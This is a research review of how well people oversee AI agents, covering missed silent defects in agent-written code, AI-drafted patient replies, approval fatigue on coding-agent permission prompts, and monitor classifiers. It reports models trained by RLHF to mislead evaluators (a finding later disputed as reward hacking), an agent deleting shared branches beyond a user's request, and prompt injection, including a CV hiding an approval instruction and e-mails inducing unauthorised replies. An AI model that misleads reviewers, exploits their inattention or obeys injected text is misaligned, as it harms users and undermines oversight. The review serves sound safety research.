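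Participants readily identified the visible failures, which isn't surprising, since they couldn't hand over their work until the checks passed. They did much worse with the silent defects, recognising 32 (45%) and fixing 28 (39%) of the 71 with a recorded outcome. The number who fixed a defect ranged from 9 of 12 people for the easiest to 1 of 12 for the hardest.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent defect. Average confidence was 4.1 on the task where one of the twelve participants succeeded and 4.5 on the task where nine did. Asking reviewers how confident they are would therefore be a poor way to find work that needs further review.

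Few of these failures came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond what the study required, but it often stopped short of the defect:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---:|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Exposed the defect but misread the evidence | 5 |
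| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

A generic check is one that would suit almost any program, such as rerunning the example in the instructions or asking the agent to "check" its code. In the task about charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, even though cancellations were part of the task. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the problem at once, because the balance should have been zero.

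In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five more, the participant's own test exposed the defect, but they didn't realise what the result meant, so more testing would have helped very little in these cases.

People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Part of that difference is presumably repair time, so it doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more defects. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Less effective reviewers could easily look busier in a log of clicks and keystrokes.

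Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants improved after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the requirements, and they interpreted the results of those checks better. Their confidence hardly changed.

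A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive.

Participants in the experiment had more reason to be suspicious than they would in ordinary work, because four of the six solutions started out defective. But unlike in ordinary work, nothing depended on the code, and one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

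### Watching the agent work

If people struggle to judge finished work, they might do better by watching the agent produce it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with *dark patterns*, which are manipulative web designs such as a consent box that is already ticked. They built 16 mock shopping, social media and video pages with one dark pattern each. The 22 participants completed eight tasks themselves and oversaw eight by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They oversaw the agent by watching a recording, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what it was doing.

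Overseers avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, and less often on two. On the other four, everybody avoided it in both conditions. These are some of the results:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Data-sharing box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
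| Confusingly worded consent | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about eleven people, so the fall in the last row could easily be chance.

The agent probably accounts for some of the improvement. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations, including the extra item in the basket, and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Overseers later did worst on those five, which fill the last five rows of the table. On these designs, where the agent was likely to leave the decision to a person, people still dealt well with ticked boxes and confusing wording but often let the other three through.

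Overseers also avoided manipulations they hadn't noticed. They often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so escaped a manipulation elsewhere on the page. This caution is useful, but it would also stop some sound tasks. The experiment can't show how many, because every page contained a manipulation.

People noticed slightly less when overseeing the agent, reporting that they saw no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to *attentional tunnelling*, in which overseers looked at whatever the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." An overseer who hasn't seen the other options can judge whether the chosen product is acceptable, but not whether it was a good choice.

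A better display might direct people's attention to the right places. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a *trace*, a record of its steps in text and screenshots. In their first study, 12 people tried several tasks, including one about how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Six people received an answer based on such an estimate, and only three noticed.

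The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a trace. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people identified 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65%, but took longer. The tasks differed between types of summary, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that kind of judgement, because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

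For the final study, the researchers combined the list with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when a person caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
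| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display but apparently caught no more of them. Judging from the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly because false alarms fell from two to none.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases, although the estimate is imprecise because the study was small. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent recorded as met, even if the agent was mistaken. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues plausibly suggest these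 ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

### Replies that physicians send to patients

Physicians make similar mistakes with AI-drafted text. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians edited out the errors before sending their replies.

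According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with the errors in the drafts. Physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

If those ranges describe the individual drafts, at least four physicians edited each faulty draft without fully correcting its error. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would misjudge these physicians. They may have improved the tone or added a sentence but left the dangerous part in.

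The simulation made the task harder because the patients were fictional, so the physicians had no memory of treating them. It may also have made the task easier, because faulty drafts were fairly common, at 4 in 18. In a separate study that Mass General Brigham describes, reviewers judged 7% of AI-drafted replies unsafe to send unedited.

Clinicians in real hospitals seem to rely on the drafts much less. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a 16-week pilot in a Dutch-speaking setting, in which 100 clinicians sent 919 replies. They started 42% of the replies from a blank page and the rest from the AI's draft, but they kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only about a quarter of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other live pilots also made little use of drafts and edited nearly all the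 ones they used.

Clinicians may reject drafts because they are too long or sound wrong, so these figures don't show how many errors clinicians recognise. An error in an unused draft can't harm a patient, but if drafts become more pleasant to read and clinicians use more of them, patients could be exposed to more of the remaining errors.

### Training models on people's approval

These experiments raise the possibility that an AI system could become better at getting approval without becoming better at its work. Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. This training can reward wrong answers if people approve of them.

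Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements.

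Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. But its wrong answers were harder to spot. Before training, an argument might start by defending one choice and end by defending the other, and a faulty program typically failed the evaluator's first test. After training, arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing,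 while faulty programs could pass all the evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests.

Later work casts serious doubt on the claim about training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. In the full version of their critique, they acknowledge that their experimental evidence is partial, but argue that the bugs are enough to threaten the original paper's conclusions.

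So the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence about reviewers, because people did accept the wrong answers, whatever led the models to write them. Reviewers with a short time limit were easier to fool when wrong answers were consistent or wrong programs passed simple tests.

### Why finished work gets less scrutiny

The results suggest that people decide how closely to check work partly by how it looks. A garbled sentence, a crash or a contradiction prompts them to investigate. Fluent text and passing checks remove those cues, but the work may still be wrong.

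Interviews support this explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their main experiment. One didn't review much of a coding agent's work unless the result didn't work. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study also checked the agent's work only when something in the result seemed unlikely.

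Judging work by its polish is usually a reasonable way to save time. When a person writes a report, clumsy prose and careless arithmetic often go together because the same haste causes both. Language models weaken that connection because they can write smoothly even when they are wrong. Sarah Preum, who co-wrote an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinics, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Her team found that AI drafts of replies to patients often lacked clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026).

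Passing automated checks is evidence of quality, but only for the faults the checks can detect. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs are faulty. Six have obvious faults, of which a reviewer would catch 90%, and four have hidden faults, of which the reviewer would catch 30%. Without automated checks, the reviewer catches 6.6 of the 10 on average. If checks remove the six obvious ones first, the reviewer catches 1.2 of the remaining four, so the share the reviewer catches drops from 66% to 30% even though the reviewer is just as good as before. The checks are still worth having, because they reduce the number of faults that get through from 3.4 to 2.8. But a company that assumes its reviewers still catch two thirds of the faults that reach them would greatly overestimate how much its review catches.

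Participants who saw their first-round results had reason to be suspicious in the second round, but they still missed about half the silent defects, so missing cues can't be the whole explanation. Automation bias doesn't fully explain the misses either, because most of these participants did some checking before they accepted the agent's work. Some lacked the skill to think of the right test.

The comparison between silent defects and visible failures doesn't isolate the effect of the cue, because the faults also differed. A visible failure might be a program that returned nothing, which is easier to recognise than a mistake about refunds. A cleaner experiment would plant the same fault in every program and randomly vary whether a check exposes it. For text, researchers could put the same error in a polished draft and a clumsy one.

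### When people do catch errors

People tend to catch errors when they know what the right result should be and can compare it with what the AI produced. Most people notice two packets of rubbish bags in the basket when they meant to buy one. The refund defect was the easiest silent defect in the programming study, perhaps because everybody knows that a full refund should cancel a charge. The hardest defect merged two classes in the same room if one began just as the other ended. To find it, participants had to think of that case and remember that the classes should stay separate.

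Another participant caught a defect by noticing that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, as the task required. The participant tested this, and the program failed. The participant knew what to expect from the written requirements, so they didn't need to find anything suspicious in the code first.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who took part in the consultation can compare the note with what they remember, and a misheard word may look odd on the page. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing. The wrong answers that people missed in the other studies were similar, since the missing price or untested case often left no visible gap.

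Reviewers could therefore write down what they expect before they see the AI's work. For the billing program, they might list three transactions and the balance each should produce. For a patient's message, a physician might note the main advice before opening the draft. The reviewer could then compare the output with something other than the AI's own explanation. None of these experiments tested that procedure, and it would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, especially for a short reply, where deciding on the advice may be most of the work.

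## What happens to attention when requests are frequent and danger is rare?

People approve nearly everything, including most of the dangerous requests. The reviewers in the experiments on finished work usually spent minutes on each item, but someone using a coding agent may answer dozens of permission prompts a day, each about a single command that is almost always harmless. The largest test of how people handle such prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers stopped a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

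### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

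Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, a setting in which an automated classifier decides whether each of the agent's actions can go ahead. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

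| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person to every decision raised the share stopped by about 0.6 percentage points.

If testers had done as well on the commands the classifier missed as they did overall, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. The testers and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some were harder to recognise. Even stopping 16 would have raised the combined rate only to 90.5%, so the testers added little mainly because they stopped so few commands of any kind.

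Testers also did worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. *Approval fatigue*, the decline in care as a person answers many similar requests, would produce this pattern.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same people before and after they got tired. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 of them, which would lower the late rate even if nobody got tired. This is hard to rule out because Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command.

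Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it accounts for few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. More than four in five would still have got through, so shorter sessions and more breaks wouldn't make this kind of review reliable.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default for many customers. That is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the experiment, but nobody appears to have done so. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

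The testers may have been less careful than usual because they couldn't lose any of their own work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in ordinary work a dangerous command can look like a sensible step towards what the user wants. These differences make it hard to tell whether people would do better or worse on their own projects.

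The classifier may also have had an easier test, because it compares each action with the user's request, so a command unrelated to the task should stand out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

More importantly, the post gives no false-alarm rates for the experiment. A tester who rejected 13.6% of prompts at random would have had the same hit rate as the actual testers. The testers probably did better than chance, since Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. But their 5% hit rate late in a session isn't far above 3%, so by then some testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones. The classifier probably didn't reach its 89% hit rate by blocking nearly everything, since it blocked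 only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on Anthropic employees' work.

Testers may also differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully and the rest read none, or perhaps everyone reads about one prompt in seven. The results fit both possibilities because each tester saw only one dangerous command. An organisation could deal with the first case, but not the second, by finding its careful reviewers.

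Anthropic admitted in its earlier post that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment is strong evidence that typical testers in an artificial setting approved dangerous commands, but it doesn't show how well a motivated expert would review ten important decisions a week.

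### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that such a high rate suggests many users approve them reflexively.

As with change advisory boards, the approval rate alone can't show that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users who approve 97% reject 30 commands in 1,000, far more than are dangerous, presumably because they often want the agent to do something else.

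Two users who each reject 30 of the same 1,000 commands both have an approval rate of 97%. If only one of them rejects the one dangerous command, that user has a hit rate of 100% and the other has a hit rate of zero. A company that monitors only approval rates would see no difference between them.

For the same reason, a change in the approval rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post reported a rate of 93%, so rejections have more than halved if both posts measured the same thing. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing what they want.

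Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single commands. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That seems plausible, because users already have opinions about what a plan should do, and they don't need technical knowledge to notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal. But users may also have more reasons to object to a plan. They can reject a safe one because they prefer a different approach. The figure shows that users are willing to reject an agent's proposals, so reluctance to disagree is unlikely to explain why they approve so many commands.

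Claude Code lets users approve certain commands in advance by writing rules that allow them to run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. These permissions are practically equivalent, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear whether the percentages are of all users, in which case about half had given the agent almost unlimited permission, or only of users with a rule, in which case about a quarter had.

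Other users avoid the prompts more directly. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips all permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. A standing permission resembles a pre-authorised change, but it often lacks the limits and tests that make such a change reasonably safe.

These choices further reduce the protection that prompts provide. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users stopped 13.6% of them in sessions with prompts but none in the quarter of sessions without, they would stop only about 10% overall. Standing permissions would lower that figure further. An organisation that requires approval of every command could therefore end up with less review than one that asks about a few important commands, if its users respond by switching the prompts off.

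### Why people miss what they rarely see

Reviewers may miss a dangerous command because it is rare, as well as because they are tired. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare things the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated it by asking people to look for tools in images made of overlapping photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their main result, that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

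There are two ways this could happen. People could become worse at telling a target from everything else, or they could demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these by calculating a person's *sensitivity*, *d*′, and *criterion*, *c*, from their hit rate and false-alarm rate:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

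Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who stops 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object and the criterion rises to 1, the hit rate drops to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 2%. The reviewer now stops far fewer dangerous commands, even though sensitivity is still 2 and the reviewer can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as before.

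This shift can be sensible when danger is rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the shift avoids about 136 needless objections per 1,000 commands and lets through one more dangerous command per about 3,000 commands. That is worthwhile if the worst outcome is a messy folder, but not if the agent could wipe a company's only copy of its customer records.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was no smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices. The true average may be less than 1.8, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen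 when journals favour striking results.

The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who are repeatedly told there was no target expect more strongly that the next image won't have one. Someone using a coding agent gets similar feedback when they approve a command and it runs without harm. These studies didn't test whether the same mechanism applies there, but if it does, each harmless approval makes the next one easier to give.

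The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), which reports the research, found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A developer might see an agent propose a careless deletion once a month, but never have seen one try to send a password to an outside server. Experience with the deletions may do little to prepare the developer to catch the attempt to send a password.

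### Rare attacks by e-mail

An e-mail is more like a permission prompt than an image of overlapping objects is, since people have to read it and decide whether it is safe. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 messages in a simulated office job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%.

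Sawyer and Hancock call the implication a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. The same could happen if a person had to approve every command that a classifier allowed. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and the classifier stops 89% of the dangerous ones. The person would then have to review almost 10,000 commands, of which about one would be dangerous.

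However, the experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a post by a security company that sells training against such attacks. At a rate of 1%, each person would have received three attacks. If the three groups were about equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks depends on roughly 33 attack messages.

Later studies have been less clear. In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real e-mails and a larger set of messages. Phishing e-mails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or other private information, made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of each participant's messages. Wei found no significant difference between the groups in sensitivity, criterion or the share of attacks missed. This is a failed replication of the result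 that matters most here, though it doesn't prove that rarity has no effect.

In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) found an effect of rarity in one of three experiments, but it was on sensitivity (how well people told phishing from ordinary email), not on the criterion (how readily they called a message phishing). Throughout, people detected phishing at close to chance levels and were overconfident. If people can barely tell an attack from an ordinary message, making attacks rarer can't make their detection much worse.

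The low-prevalence effect is therefore well established for images but uncertain for text. It may well be part of the reason the hit rate in Anthropic's experiment was only 13.6%, since a tester would normally have seen only harmless commands before the dangerous one. But Anthropic didn't vary how often danger appeared, so nobody knows how much the effect contributed.

### Three ways to miss a dangerous command

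Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may only have meant the copies on their own computer. Someone asked to approve this command could miss the danger in three ways:

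- *Not looking.* They click "approve" without reading the command.
- *Not expecting danger.* They read it and see that it deletes branches, but assume it is fine because they asked for a clean-up.
- *Not understanding.* They read it carefully and wonder whether it is safe, but don't know that it deletes the shared branches.

There is some evidence for each. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses this explained most of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect,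 partly because some of their analyses found only weak evidence against it. They also cite eye-tracking studies in which people often never looked directly at rare targets, and were more likely to dismiss the ones they did look at.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses happened because people responded too quickly, and that people caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A short delay before an approved command runs, with a button to cancel it, might let reviewers catch similar mistakes, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who hadn't read the command or didn't see the danger.

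Caruso and colleagues measured a shift in criterion, and Braz and colleagues found that people catch more flaws when asked to look for security issues. Both results are evidence that expectations matter. But a warning didn't help most of the people who had missed the unchecked quantity, so more attention wouldn't have been enough for them.

Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish these causes, because it recorded only whether testers approved the command. Testers would stop 13.6% of dangerous commands if they properly read a fifth of prompts and recognised 68% of the dangerous commands they read, or if they read every prompt and recognised only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Halving the number of prompts could let people read twice the share and stop twice as many dangerous commands in the first case, but would make no difference in the second. The decline over a session, if it is real,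 suggests that attention or expectations changed, since people are unlikely to forget what a command does while they work.

Researchers could find out why people approve dangerous commands by asking them about a command as soon as they approve it. Someone who can't say what the command was probably didn't look. Someone who describes its effect correctly but hadn't thought of it as a risk wasn't expecting danger, and someone who gets the effect wrong didn't understand the command. An organisation could do the same with its own staff, using planted commands that never run.

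Planted commands might also make people expect danger more often. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, as a shift in criterion would. This suggests that users who regularly encounter planted dangers would reject more harmless commands.

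If people don't understand a command, they need more knowledge or a clearer prompt. "Delete 14 branches on the shared server, including 9 that other people created" is much easier to judge than the command. But somebody has to make sure the description is accurate, and the agent that proposed the command isn't a safe source. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and it could mislead a human reviewer too.

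## Can reviewers judge the security of a prompt or an agent's configuration?

A careful reviewer can work out what a configuration change will allow an AI system to do, but can't reliably tell from the text how the system will behave.

No published controlled experiment seems to have measured how often reviewers catch a security-relevant change to a system prompt. In the closest experiments, participants had to pick out malicious agent tools or review documentation with planted instructions, and most did badly. One likely reason for the lack of evidence is that, as *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) notes, companies rarely publish their system prompts. That study had to rely on 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors.

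### Why a sentence is harder to judge than a line of code

A line of code that rejects refunds above $50 rejects them every time, and a reviewer who understands the line knows what it does. The same rule in a system prompt only makes such refunds less likely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a paper on coding agents and their rules files, cites a test in which compliance with a set of rules was 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt and 88.3% when the researchers turned them into checks outside the model.

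The size of an effect is also hard for reviewers to guess. The same paper cites a study in which one added sentence raised the share of agents' choices that favoured the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Another study, of 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, found that the structure of a rules file had no detectable effect.

Developers' prompt edits don't always have the effect they intend. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects. The researchers tried to run prompts before and after a documented change, but could do so in only 7 of 101 projects. In four of the seven, the output changed as the developer had intended. In two it didn't change, even though one of the developers had added examples for the model to follow, and in one it changed in an unintended way. Seven cases are too few to establish a failure rate,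 but the difficulty of running these comparisons suggests that many developers couldn't easily have checked their edits either.

A sentence's effect also depends on the text around it. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 changes that made a prompt inconsistent. One prompt included an instruction to write chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and, later, "Keep it short!" A reviewer who sees only the changed lines would miss a conflict like this.

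The same prompt can behave differently on another model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that an application passed all its tests on one version of GPT-4, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers that update a hosted model without changing the address customers use. A company's approved prompt can then start to behave differently without any change for a reviewer to approve.

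The differences between models can be much larger where security is concerned. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave an e-mail assistant a tool for sending messages and instructions to use it only when appropriate. In some trials, the user asked only for a summary of their inbox, so the assistant shouldn't have replied to anyone. The researchers compared an ordinary model with a version that had extra training to resist manipulation by the material it reads:

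| E-mail in the inbox | Ordinary model sent a reply | Version with extra training sent a reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falsely claims that a reply is already authorised | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Makes no such claim | 49.8% | 85.1% |

Some of the e-mails in the second row said that an automatic reply would be fine, so they weren't entirely neutral, but the user hadn't authorised a reply in either case. A reviewer asked to approve a switch to the second model would have had good reason to expect an improvement. Neither model sent anything on a separate set of 4,300 e-mails with cruder planted instructions, so that result alone would also have reassured a reviewer.

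### Instructions hidden in the material

The extra training was meant to prevent *prompt injection*, in which text that an AI system reads makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. An applicant could hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model might obey.

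This resembles SQL injection, one of the flaws planted in the code-review experiments. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark which part is data, or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions from the applicant.

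David C therefore doubts that developers will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. He recommends assuming that an attacker may succeed and using ordinary software to limit what the system can then do.

The planted text arrives in an e-mail or on a web page after a reviewer has approved the change. Even if the system prompt is clear, consistent and well meant, the system can be dangerous because of what it reads and what it can do afterwards.

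Filtering out anything that looks like an instruction wouldn't solve the problem, because a false statement can mislead the assistant just as well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an e-mail that requests a travel refund and claims the head of department has approved it. If the claim is true, the assistant should act on it. They tested two filters on e-mails with and without such claims of authority, and both performed close to chance.

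They also argue informally that no fixed rule can block every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests, since an attacker can always claim whatever would make the request legitimate. This argument is persuasive when the system has only the e-mail to go on, but weaker when the system can check the claim elsewhere, for example in a register of approvals that only heads of department can edit. Some claims, such as a customer's claim that a vase arrived broken, are harder to check.

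### A two-line change to a support assistant

Suppose a shop has an AI assistant that reads customers' e-mails, looks up their orders, issues refunds and drafts replies for staff to send. Somebody proposes a two-line change called "Help customers track parcels" that gives the assistant access to the web and deletes the instruction "ask before refunding more than $50".

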